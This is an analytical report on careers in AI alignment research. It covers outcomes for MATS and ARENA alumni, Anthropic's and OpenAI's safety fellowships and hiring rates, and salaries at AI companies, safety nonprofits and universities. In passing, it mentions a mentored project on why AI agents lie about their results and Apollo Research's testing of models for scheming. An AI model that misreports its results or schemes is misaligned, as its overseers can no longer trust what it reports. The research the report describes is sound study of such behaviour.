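The 72 respondents were 46% of roughly 157 alumni. The share of all alumni doing alignment research could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to be doing alignment research as those who did, the share would be about 57%. So most of these early alumni probably stayed in the field.

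The survey is much less useful for identifying their sector, because the 49% covers every kind of employer. Since 21 of the 72 respondents were independent researchers, the number at companies could have been anywhere from close to zero to 51 (71%). Industry's 65% share of new AI PhDs falls within that range.

### Five months after the 2024 extension

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to its spring 2024 extension. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement and a good research plan, and had to find their own funding, which usually came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another grant-maker. The extension ended in late July, and 18 of the 36 answered a follow-up survey or interview about five months later.

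Six of the 18 (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were in PhD programmes and three (17%) had no job. One had co-founded a safety organisation, and another was building skills in an industry job outside safety. MATS's summary lists one person at a technical safety organisation, but the main text of the same report lists about 17%, or three people, at established organisations. The larger number is probably the complete one, because it brings the total to 18.

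Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working on AI safety full time, and four more (22%) were doing some safety-related work. That leaves three people, the same number as had no job, so the person in an industry job outside safety seems to have been counted as doing some safety-related work. This suggests that the second category is loose.

Only half of the group replied, so the share working full time on AI safety could be between 31% and 81%, and the share without a job between 8% and 58%.

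The group may also differ from MATS fellows in general. People who found a job straight after the main programme had less reason to apply for an extension, which would make these results look worse than a whole cohort's. But mentors had to endorse everyone who was accepted, so the extension probably left out some of the weaker researchers.

Ten of the 18 respondents were independent researchers or PhD students. Like the computing PhDs who take postdocs, many had probably not yet made a lasting choice between companies, nonprofits, government and universities.

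Some people did independent research while they looked for a permanent job. MATS surveyed 16 of the fellows at the end of the extension, and almost all wanted to join an existing organisation, as their first or second choice. Five months later, few had got what they wanted, and most attempts to join frontier companies had failed. The clear successes were two people who had planned to do PhDs, one who had planned to found an organisation and one who joined a safety organisation. The last said the job "probably only happened because of MATS".

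This makes it harder to use destinations as evidence about pay. A fellow who applies to a company, is rejected and then lives on a research grant has the same recorded destination as one who turned down a company salary to stay independent. The first fellow's destination doesn't show whether higher pay would have attracted them.

MATS reports that roughly half of its fellows are international, and that fellows from outside the US consistently raised visas, location and funding as constraints. At the time of the extension, visitors could spend up to six months doing independent research in London, while the US typically limited non-citizens' visits to three months. Some fellows' options may depend more on where they can get a visa than on what each employer pays.

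### Why trained researchers can struggle to find jobs

MATS called the three fellows' unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. The common problems it listed included having no backup plan, struggling to move from supervised research to an industry role, and lacking technical skills or research experience. It also pointed to a gap between the number of safety jobs and the number of researchers who want them.

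About a year later, Ryan Kidd, who co-runs MATS, instead emphasized in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that hiring managers have money and open roles but can't find enough people who meet their standards. FAR AI, for example, was doubling in size every year.

Kidd attributes this to a shortage of supervision. Safety teams are growing quickly and have few layers of management, so one manager may already be responsible for 10 or 20 people. A new junior researcher has to be good enough to justify the extra supervision, and managers prefer people who can soon lead projects. Many people who retrain for a few months don't reach that level.

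The jobs available also depend on the type of researcher. MATS interviewed 31 research leaders and hiring managers, and Kidd said most jobs are for people who can run experiments and advance an existing line of research. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most want managers who also have research experience. There are few openings for people whose strength is inventing new lines of research, because those who are good at it usually run an organisation already.

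Kidd has a stake in this account, since MATS exists to bring people up to employers' standards. But fellows' answers to the 2024 exit survey support it. At least 60% worried about whether they had enough technical skill or experience, and some mentioned top labs asking for three to five years of engineering work.

Jobs and qualified people can also be scarce at the same time. If most vacancies need an experienced researcher, employers will leave posts unfilled while recent fellows are out of work. The outcomes for extension fellows fit this explanation: about 75% published their research in some form, but only about three of the 18 who replied had jobs at established organisations. Publishing probably helps, but it doesn't show that someone can lead a team.

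Kidd also said that people who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average than those with less, and that many people would do well to stay in academia through a PhD. The four fellows who went into PhD programmes may therefore be preparing for a later safety job. It will be years before anyone knows whether that job will be at a company, a nonprofit or a university.

### The 80% and 75% claims

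MATS's more recent figures are much less detailed. A notice for its summer 2026 round reports that "about 80% of alumni" were working in AI safety or security and gives a total of 446 fellows. Another notice for the same round says that the 80% refers to alumni who MATS counted as graduating before 2025. That group is smaller than 446, so the figures don't show that about 357 people were working in the field. Neither notice gives the group's size or the number of people whose jobs MATS could establish.

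The 80% is close to the 78% from the 2024 survey. If MATS got the newer figure by looking alumni up, as it had said it was starting to do, the similarity would suggest that those who didn't answer the survey weren't much less likely to stay in the field. If the figure comes from another voluntary survey, it may have the same bias as the 2024 one.

The later figure of 75% also includes people who finished in 2025. If 80% of the older alumni were still in the field, the share among the 2025 group must have been below 75%. That wouldn't be surprising, because they'd had less time to find a job.

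MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* names 24 organisations that have hired its alumni and four academic groups they have joined, but gives no breakdown by employer. Only four of the 24 are large AI developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. One, the UK AI Security Institute, is part of a government, and most of the others are nonprofits or safety startups.

Anthropic would appear on this list once whether it had hired two MATS alumni or 60. The large companies could therefore employ a much bigger share of alumni than four names out of 28 would suggest.

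Founders are also hard to assign to a sector. According to MATS, around 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Workshop Labs. These startups include nonprofits such as Timaeus, so a founder could count towards either the nonprofit sector or industry. A survey with a single "industry" category would also group people who start a small company that tests AI systems with those who join a frontier company, although their positions are very different.

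The careers that MATS describes on the same page include several moves between employers:

- Johannes Treutlein took part in MATS in summer 2022, started a PhD at CHAI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.
- Thomas Larsen went from MATS to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, then founded an advocacy group and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.
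- Jay Bailey did a funded research project after MATS, later worked at the UK AI Security Institute and is now at Arcadia Impact, another AI safety organisation.

Treutlein moved from a university to a company, while Larsen has changed employers but stayed in the nonprofit sector. MATS chose these people to promote the programme, so their careers are examples of moves people make and don't show how common those moves are.

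About 75% of fellows now continue into a MATS-funded extension, whereas those who stayed on in spring 2024 had to find their own grants. Some people who would have called themselves independent researchers in 2024 would probably call themselves MATS fellows today, so a fall in the share of independent researchers in a future survey wouldn't be enough to show that more alumni have found permanent jobs.

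### Fellows who do another fellowship

The LinkedIn analysis of AI safety fellows, a manual review of the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, also found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of those 139, 80 had done one before the fellowship in question and 72 had done one afterwards.

| Fellowship | People | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
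|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos Network | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

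The rows add up to more than 647, presumably because some people attended two of the nine programmes. The totals cover more than alignment researchers, because about a third of the fellows were at GovAI, Talos, Tarbell or IAPS, which train people mainly for policy work or journalism.

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, a difference too large to put down to chance. More MATS fellows had done another fellowship before MATS than after it, while the reverse was true for ERA fellows. This fits with people using ERA as an earlier step and MATS as a later one.

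The gap probably exaggerates how quickly MATS fellows finish their training. Someone who does three months at ERA and then three at Pivotal counts as repeating a fellowship, but someone who extends their time at MATS to a year doesn't. The dataset also includes people who were still in their fellowship and couldn't yet have done another, so the overall figure of 11.1% must somewhat underestimate how many eventually will.

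A second fellowship isn't necessarily a sign of failure, because fellowships give people an income and a mentor while they change careers, and some may need six months of this where others need three. It would be more worrying if people kept doing fellowships because nobody would hire them. This may be true of some people, since a few of the 2024 MATS fellows wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option. But the totals imply that only about 13 of the 647 people (2%) had done fellowships both before and after the one in question, so doing three or more seems to be rare.

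These counts are more reliable than the dataset's figures on who works in AI safety. The author counted fellowships from the programmes each person listed, but judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether someone worked in AI safety, and used AI tools to help extract the data. The resulting share working in AI safety was very similar to MATS's own figure, which is mildly reassuring, but the author describes these results as directional.

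The author estimated that about 30 fellows (4.5%) worked at frontier companies, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. Most alignment researchers at these companies would be on such teams. The dataset already lists people's employers, so someone could count the excluded fellows without running a new survey.

The links between programmes suggest two fairly separate tracks. On the technical side, 13 people had moved between MATS and SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs people with research mentors. Another nine had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects. On the policy side, GovAI had 13 links with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos.

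Some policy fellows go to places that hardly appear in the technical data. The fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, had a record 74 participants in 2025, and alumni of GovAI's programmes went on to places including the US Senate and Google DeepMind. By contrast, none of CHAI's 15 former PhD students works in government. Counting technical and policy fellows together would therefore probably make government look like a more common destination for alignment researchers than it is.

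### Training courses as feeders

Courses such as ARENA mostly prepare people for the next stage, so few participants have a new job when they finish. ARENA reported that at the end of its fourth round, in October 2024, four of the 33 participants already had a full-time AI safety position or were due to start one within four months. Another 24 were applying for such roles or planning to.

In ARENA's fifth round, which ended in May 2025, eight of 28 participants had confirmed offers of full-time positions, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, and 19 were applying or planning to apply. Most of the eight already had their offers when the course began and came largely to learn skills that would help them in those positions.

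The number with job offers fell back to four of 27 in the sixth round, in autumn 2025. At least two more participants were going through hiring processes, and 23 said they were applying for jobs or planning to, according to ARENA. Three of the four who weren't looking for a job had offers, so one of the 23 must have had one too.

In the eighth round, in 2026, six of 26 participants had a safety position or offer by the end, bringing the total for these four rounds to 22 of 114 (19%). The share who got one because of the course must be much lower, since most of the people with one in the fifth round, and all six in the eighth, had it before the course.

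Differences between rounds in how many people got offers probably depend more on whom ARENA admitted than on how well it taught them. The fifth round included eight people who were already alignment researchers, and eight participants finished with offers. The sixth included one alignment researcher, and four participants finished with offers. ARENA used the last week of both rounds for career talks and advice, so that support doesn't explain the difference.

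The selection of participants also limits how much a course can change people's plans. On average, participants in the fifth round rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.9 out of 10 before the course and 8.4 after it. The average rose from 7.7 to 8.2 in the fourth round and from 7.7 to 8.4 in the sixth. Two people in the fourth round became less sure, which ARENA counts as a useful result because a few weeks is a fairly short time to spend finding out that a career doesn't suit someone.

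In larger courses, a much smaller share of participants already work in AI safety. The organisers of one course offered places to 342 people and judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working in the field. The same number of alumni in safety jobs would therefore be much stronger evidence of an effect for that course than for ARENA, where eight of the 28 people in one round were already alignment researchers.

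ARENA names METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as employers of its alumni, and none of them is a frontier company. It also names three research programmes that alumni have joined, MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, but doesn't say how many people went to each employer or programme. At least one alumna has joined a frontier company. Liza Tennant was a PhD researcher at University College London when she took part in ARENA's fifth round in spring 2025, and she was working at Google DeepMind when she returned to give a talk that September.

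In the LinkedIn dataset, seven of the 218 MATS fellows (3%) had moved from ARENA to MATS, and about 85% had no earlier fellowship at all. The true number who came from ARENA is probably higher, since some people may leave a five-week course off their profile. Even so, most MATS fellows seem to come from outside these programmes. ARENA may be an important route for its own participants without being a major source of MATS fellows.

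### Comparing the published outcomes

ARENA surveys people before most of them know where they will work, while MATS's later surveys miss about half of its alumni. If programs asked everyone for their employer a year after they leave, and looked up those who don't respond, they would mostly avoid both problems. The answers would also supply the data needed to fill in the last column of this table.

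| Programme | Date | People covered | Replies | Outcome | Company jobs shown separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | 2024 | About 157 | 72 (46%) | 78% doing alignment research | No |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | 36 | 18 (50%) | 61% full time on AI safety, 17% without a job | Only in part |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | Advertised for summer 2026 | Not given | Not given | 80% in AI safety or security | No |
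| MATS, alumni from before 2026 | 2026 | Not given | Not given | 75% in alignment, transparency and security | No |
| Nine fellowships, LinkedIn dataset | Not given | 647 | No survey | 11% did another fellowship afterwards | Only jobs outside safety teams |
| ARENA, fourth round | October 2024 | 33 | Not given | 4 with a safety position | No |
| ARENA, fifth round | May 2025 | 28 | 28 | 8 with a safety offer, most from before the course | No |
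| ARENA, sixth round | October 2025 | 27 | 27 | 4 with a safety offer | No |
| ARENA, eighth round | June 2026 | 26 | 26 | 6 with a safety position, all from before the course | No |

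## How do AI companies recruit alignment researchers, and how many do they take?

AI companies find alignment researchers through open applications, referrals from people who have worked with them, and fellowships that also serve as long job trials. Only Anthropic seems to publish a hiring rate for its fellowship. More than 35% of its past fellows have joined the company, probably 50 to 70 people since early 2025. No company appears to publish how many alignment researchers it hires in total. Some researchers who work elsewhere first tried to join an AI company and failed.

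### Open applications

The most direct route is to answer a job advert. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind's advert for a job in London, required at minimum a relevant degree or equivalent experience, three years of software development, machine-learning engineering or research, and some experience of working with research teams. It listed safety research only as a preference. An experienced engineer new to safety could therefore qualify, while a recent graduate with two safety fellowships probably couldn't.

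In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that frontier companies separate safety research from implementation. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies fill the implementation jobs mostly from their existing engineers, who already know the internal systems, so an alignment fellowship is mainly useful for getting a research job.

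### Referrals from mentors

Employers told MATS that they learned much more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Independent fellowships let company researchers work with candidates. Over several months, a mentor sees how a fellow chooses problems, how quickly they work and how much help they need, and can then recommend them to a hiring manager. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes projects in London with mentors including Victoria Krakovna, from the company's AGI safety and alignment team. One possible project is to find out why AI agents lie about their results.

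Of 106 alumni analysed from the 2025 MATS survey, 21 said a reference from their mentor was part of how the programme helped them. More credited better skills (32), a stronger CV (30) or professional connections (24). These numbers are only a rough guide to how often referrals matter, because the survey attracted mostly engaged alumni and the question wasn't specifically about company jobs.

An employer may not learn enough about a candidate even from a full fellowship. Some of the people MATS interviewed said that three months was often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many people.

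### The Anthropic Fellows Program

In a company-run fellowship, the company selects the fellows, mentors them and can then hire them. Anthropic had done something similar informally before it started its fellowship. When it announced the programme, it said that it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and that several of its staff had started that way.

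The first cohort, a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, started in March 2025. Anthropic offered each fellow $2,100 a week, plus about $10,000 a month for computing, human data and other research costs. Fellows had weekly research meetings with their mentors and talked to them on Slack. The fellows weren't Anthropic employees, didn't work from its offices and used only publicly available models. The aim was for each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

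Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its four-month fellowship. Mentors pitch projects, which fellows choose from and then help shape. The computing budget is about $15,000 a month.

The stipend has risen 83%, to $3,850 a week. Because the programme is also shorter, total pay has risen only about a fifth, from roughly $55,000 to $67,000. Fellows in the UK get less. Their £2,310 a week would match the American stipend only if a pound were worth $1.67, and it has been worth much less than that for years.

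Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, manages the process and hosts many of the fellows. Fellows must already have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. It does sponsor visas for permanent staff, so the fellowship excludes some people whom the company could hire through an open application.

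By May 2026, the programme had expanded beyond alignment to include security, economics, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine-learning systems (Anthropic, 2026). The last two could easily involve capabilities work, so future hiring rates for the whole programme may be less informative about alignment researchers.

### What Anthropic's hiring figures measure

Anthropic has published several conversion rates, meaning the percentage of fellows it later hired or offered a job. These rates look similar but measure different things.

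| Published | Figure | What it counts | Which fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the programme page, undated | Over 40% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety | First cohort |
| January and March 2026 | Over 40% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| May 2026 | 25–50% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety | "Past cohorts" |

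The first cohort's figure of "over 40%", which survives in a job-board copy of Anthropic's text, covers very few people. If the cohort was as large as planned, that means about five to seven hires, and one hire more or less would have changed the rate by seven to ten percentage points.

The 35% covers many more fellows. If all of the 200 or so had finished, at least 70 would have joined Anthropic. But the cohort that started on 20 July 2026 was due to run until November, and if a quarter of the 200 were still in the programme, the number hired would be nearer 50. Either way, Anthropic has hired many more fellows as the programme has grown, even if the share it hires has fallen a little.

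The 25–50% figure is an offer rate. Anthropic doesn't explain the range, but it probably runs from the cohort with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. In March, Anthropic was still advertising a rate of over 40%, so either a cohort with a lower rate brought down the bottom of the range or the company described the same results more cautiously.

Most fellows who get an offer from Anthropic probably take it. If more than 35% of fellows joined and no more than 50% got an offer, at least 70% of the offers led to a hire. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures came out several months apart and may cover different cohorts.

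Anthropic has also revised its claim about publications. In March it said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By May the 80% referred to "one of our earlier cohorts", and it now says that over 65% of all fellows have published work. The figure may have fallen partly because recent fellows have had less time to finish a paper, and they have also had less time to get a job.

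These figures don't show where the other fellows went. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" work on safety at other organisations, but gives no number.

### Similar schemes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is a pilot safety fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides mentors, a monthly stipend and computing support (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, but don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems. They have to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The first cohort is still in its first month, so there is no conversion rate yet.

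OpenAI also runs a better-known residency, which isn't specifically about safety. In 2025 it paid an annualised salary of $210,000, or about $105,000 for six months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025). That is slightly more per week than Anthropic pays its fellows. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many residents it hires, and a total wouldn't show how many went into alignment.

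Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run its own safety fellowship. It advertises a general Student Researcher Program, and its safety staff mentor people through MATS. If it hires a MATS fellow whom one of its researchers mentored, MATS has worked much like Anthropic's fellowship, but the hire won't appear in any company's conversion rate.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) accurately describes the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes as part of a wider trend of AI developers funding outside research. But Anthropic also advertises for people who would be interested in a permanent job there, so its fellowship is a recruitment channel too.

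Independent fellowships pay much less. For summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, plus housing, meals and travel. Housing and meals would have to be worth $2,600 a week to close the gap with Anthropic, which seems implausible even in Berkeley. Constellation's own five-month programme, the Astra Fellowship, falls in between at $8,400 a month.

| Programme | Length | Weekly stipend | Computing budget |
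|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | 6 months | $2,100 | About $10,000 a month, including other research costs |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Nearly 5 months | Not in the announcement | Amount not in the announcement |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250, plus housing and meals | $12,000 in total |
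| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | About $1,480, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month |
| Astra Fellowship, 2026 | 5 months | About $1,940 | About $15,000 a month |

The difference in research budgets between MATS and Anthropic's programme has nearly disappeared. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, slightly more than Anthropic does. Someone who chose MATS would be paid less but would probably still be able to run experiments.

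### Does a company fellowship change where people work?

Anthropic could probably have hired some of its fellows directly, because people who apply to its programme presumably like the company and the selection process looks a lot like a job interview. Selection therefore affects the conversion rate, just as it affects destination shares, so a rate of 35% doesn't show that the fellowship caused 35% of its fellows to join Anthropic.

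The wording of the adverts strengthens this selection. For the first cohort, Anthropic wanted people who were excited about doing safety research full-time after the fellowship, but didn't specify where. By January 2026 it was also looking for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". But the reported rate was already over 40% for the first cohort, so the new wording can't be the main reason for it.

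The best reason to think the fellowship changes careers is that it accepts people who would otherwise struggle to get hired. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. A physicist who spends four months producing a good safety paper with an Anthropic mentor is much less risky to hire afterwards. Whether the fellowship taught them something or only revealed how good they already were, they have a job that they probably wouldn't have got through an open application.

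This still leaves open whether the fellowship takes researchers away from nonprofits and universities. If the physicist would otherwise have stayed in physics, Anthropic gains a safety researcher and no other safety organisation loses one. If they would have joined METR, the fellowship has moved them from a nonprofit to a company. The original programme was aimed at mid-career technical people who wanted to enter the field, which suggests the first case was fairly common. However, participants in MATS and similar programmes can also apply, and they are more likely to have had other safety jobs available to them.

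The fellowship may increase the number of researchers at Anthropic or only change who they are. If the company had a fixed number of safety jobs and would have filled them anyway, each fellow it hired displaced another candidate. If it lacked people it trusted enough to hire, the fellowship added to its staff. MATS's interviews suggest that both limits exist, on jobs and on trusted candidates.

### What limits hiring

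Ryan Kidd of MATS and the employers it interviewed attribute limited hiring at technical organisations mainly to a shortage of people who can supervise juniors. The shortage also makes organisations very cautious about hiring, because a bad hire takes up senior staff time they can't spare.

Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. Better training for junior researchers wouldn't have led these organisations to hire more. MATS doesn't say which organisations they were or how many of the 23 interviewees reported headcount limits.

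The skill employers valued most and had the most trouble finding was "research taste", the ability to choose promising problems and set sensible priorities without constant guidance. They also wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, write code suited to how long it needs to last, and coordinate with other teams.

Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models and OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems, so neither group gets much practice with the company's own code. These fellowships seem to be good trials for research jobs but much weaker preparation for implementation work. People interviewed by MATS suggested giving fellows shared computing clusters and large codebases to practise on, and a standard written evaluation from their mentor to show other employers.

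AI tools may make it harder for junior researchers to get hired. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice, which creates problems that have to be fixed later. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement who could direct AI systems. When a reader asked MATS whether the predictions in its 2024 report on hiring had come true, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, so these newer forecasts don't have much of a track record.

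For policy jobs, by contrast, employers most wanted people who had worked in government and understood how agencies and legislatures make decisions. MATS did fewer interviews for policy jobs, and it describes the whole exercise as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

### How many jobs are open?

Nobody seems to have published a current count of safety openings at companies, nonprofits, governments and universities. The closest substitute is Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), which covers all kinds of jobs at the leading AI companies. They found that in early March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%.

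Their figures also imply that OpenAI had roughly 50 research openings. Its 21 roles related to designing its own chips made up 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 listings, of which 7% were for research. Most of those research roles were probably not in alignment, and MATS alone trains about 120 fellows in a cohort.

But the number of listings can differ a lot from the number of hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A company may also hire a former fellow without advertising a job. So Anthropic's 50 to 70 hires from its fellowship are better evidence of its total hiring than its research listings are, although they leave out anyone hired another way.

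### Did people outside companies choose to be there?

One respondent to the 2024 MATS alumni survey wanted to keep working on AI policy in the US government because they thought good policy could do a lot to make AI safe. In the exit survey for that year's MATS extension, many fellows were undecided between a frontier company's safety team and a newer organisation.

MATS found "no clear successes" among the extension fellows who had planned to join a frontier company. At least one of them was unemployed five months later. One person got a technical job at a frontier company, but not in safety.

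This is weak evidence about how often people fail, because the exit and follow-up surveys were small and MATS doesn't say how many people answered both or how many had aimed for a frontier company. The results are also from 2024, before Anthropic's fellowship existed, so a similar group today might do better.

Lack of ability may not fully explain these failures. According to MATS, mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated in the winter 2023–24 cohort, or about 23 people, could get an offer from a company's safety team. That cohort came just before the extension. Mentors may have been generous, and some of the strongest fellows may have found jobs without doing the extension. But if the estimate was even roughly right, more fellows were good enough for these jobs than companies hired.

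Anthropic's offer rates suggest the same about a larger group. If 25–50% of fellows in each cohort got a full-time offer, at least half got none, even though the company looks for people interested in staying. Some of those without an offer may have told their mentors they preferred to go elsewhere, but many would probably have accepted one, judging by how many fellows with offers seem to have done so.

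The results for jobs in general were more encouraging in the 2024 survey of MATS alumni. Of the 72 respondents, 54% (about 39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. Some of the 39 may not have given details, so at most about 25 people, or a third of all respondents, reported accepting a job.

The 64% covers only people who got past the first interview, so it isn't a success rate for all applicants. People with good news may also have been more willing to share it. The figure includes jobs of every kind, so a researcher who joined a nonprofit after a company rejected them could count as a success. One respondent had been applying for years to any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

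A better survey would ask alumni who work outside AI companies whether they applied to one, whether they received an offer and, if so, why they turned it down.

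## How much more do AI companies pay?

AI companies pay alignment researchers far more than universities do, but their salaries are close to those of the best-paying safety nonprofits. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised alignment and safety research jobs in San Francisco at between $250,000 and $500,000 a year. METR, a nonprofit in nearby Berkeley, advertised $286,000 to $503,000. The companies also grant shares, which could roughly double a researcher's pay. That estimate is very uncertain because the companies don't advertise the size of the grants.

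### Salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's March advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus shares and benefits. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience and some familiarity with safety research, but not a PhD.

Anthropic had earlier advertised the same job at $315,000 to $340,000. That ad dates from May 2025 at the earliest, because it mentions the safety report on Claude 4, which came out that month. In ten months at most, the bottom of the range rose by 11% and the top by 47%. Anthropic can now pay experienced researchers much more, but the average salary may have risen by far less than 47%.

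Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) still listed a minimum salary of $350,000 at the end of June, according to a copy on the website Fast AI Jobs. The same site gives a median of $300,000 for research engineers, based on 89 salaries. Alignment jobs at Anthropic therefore don't seem to pay less than research engineering jobs in general, but they could pay less than capabilities jobs at Anthropic, particularly once shares are included.

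OpenAI's salaries vary more. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) lists $250,000 to $445,000, and its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) lists $295,000 to $445,000. Three other safety jobs at the company pay $380,000 to $500,000. The minimum salary therefore differs by up to $130,000 between safety teams in the same city. OpenAI describes these figures as base pay and adds shares, plus performance bonuses for eligible staff.

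All these ranges are for new hires, and a company can agree to pay more to someone it badly wants. The ranges don't show where most people start, so a midpoint is convenient for comparing employers but isn't an average salary.

### Some nonprofits match those salaries

The range of $286,000 to $503,000 is for METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, a job running evaluations of AI models that depends more on engineering than on inventing new research. The job is fairly similar to Anthropic's, and a job board dates METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026) to March, the same month as Anthropic's listing. METR's lowest salary is 18% below Anthropic's, and its highest is slightly above. METR, a nonprofit, promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and that description seems fair.

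METR's pay has risen quickly. In 2024, it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists, and the midpoint of its range has since gone up by about half. In late August 2026, METR was willing to pay more than Anthropic's advertised alignment salaries for a rare skill. It advertised $402,048 to $578,583 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to investigate incidents inside AI companies. The job requires experience of severe security breaches, so most alignment researchers wouldn't qualify.

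Redwood Research may pay even more. The *Redwood Research* page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, lists pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for empirical researchers. Redwood's own careers page doesn't give salaries, and the job board doesn't make clear whether the range is base salary only. According to the board, Redwood has at most ten employees, so very few people can earn this much. The top of the range is presumably for senior researchers, and their equivalents at AI companies probably earn more than the salaries advertised for ordinary posts.

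Another San Francisco nonprofit, Transluce, builds tools for understanding AI systems. The pay range in its job posting, *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, is $250,000 to $500,000, almost the same as the full range across OpenAI's safety jobs.

FAR AI pays much less than Anthropic. It offers $120,000 to $190,000 for its *Research Scientist* role and $150,000 to $250,000 for its *Senior Research Engineer* role. Its *Research Lead* role, for someone who can set a research agenda and lead a team, pays $170,000 to $270,000, though exceptional candidates may get more. The top of that range is $80,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's, even though the FAR AI job is more senior.

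Location explains part of the difference. FAR AI hires remotely in most countries and adjusts pay for where people live, so the lower salaries are probably for people outside the Bay Area. The adverts for scientists and engineers also seem to be older than the one for research leads, since FAR AI reports having more than 30 staff in them and more than 40 in the research lead advert. It may now pay scientists and engineers more.

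Neither point seems enough to explain a gap this large. Redwood offers $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT systems administrator, which is more than FAR AI offers any research scientist. Nonprofit status is therefore a poor guide to pay. Two of the Berkeley alignment group's 15 former PhD students work at FAR AI and one works at METR, and judging by the adverts, their salaries could differ by a factor of two or more.

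Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, is harder to classify. It offers £100,000 to £200,000 in London ($130,000 to $260,000 at $1.30 to the pound), plus shares, according to an AI-written summary on the Effective Altruism website. Ordinary nonprofits have no shares to grant, so Apollo's pay looks more like a startup's. A comparison with Anthropic's pay in San Francisco would reflect differences between the cities as well as between the employers.

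### Universities pay much less

Newly hired assistant professors in US computing departments had a median salary of $128,000 in July 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. The midpoint of Anthropic's range, $425,000, is 3.3 times as much.

This overstates the gap, because the university figure covers nine months. Professors can often pay themselves over the summer from research grants. Three extra months at the same rate would bring a new assistant professor to about $171,000, and Anthropic's midpoint would be 2.5 times that. Most professors probably earn between nine and twelve months' pay, depending on their grants.

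Promotion doesn't close the gap either. The median full professor earns $204,000 for nine months, or $272,000 with a full summer's pay. That is $78,000 less than Anthropic's lowest salary for the alignment job. Private universities pay more than public ones, but the difference for assistant professors of computer science is only $18,000 ($147,000 against $129,000).

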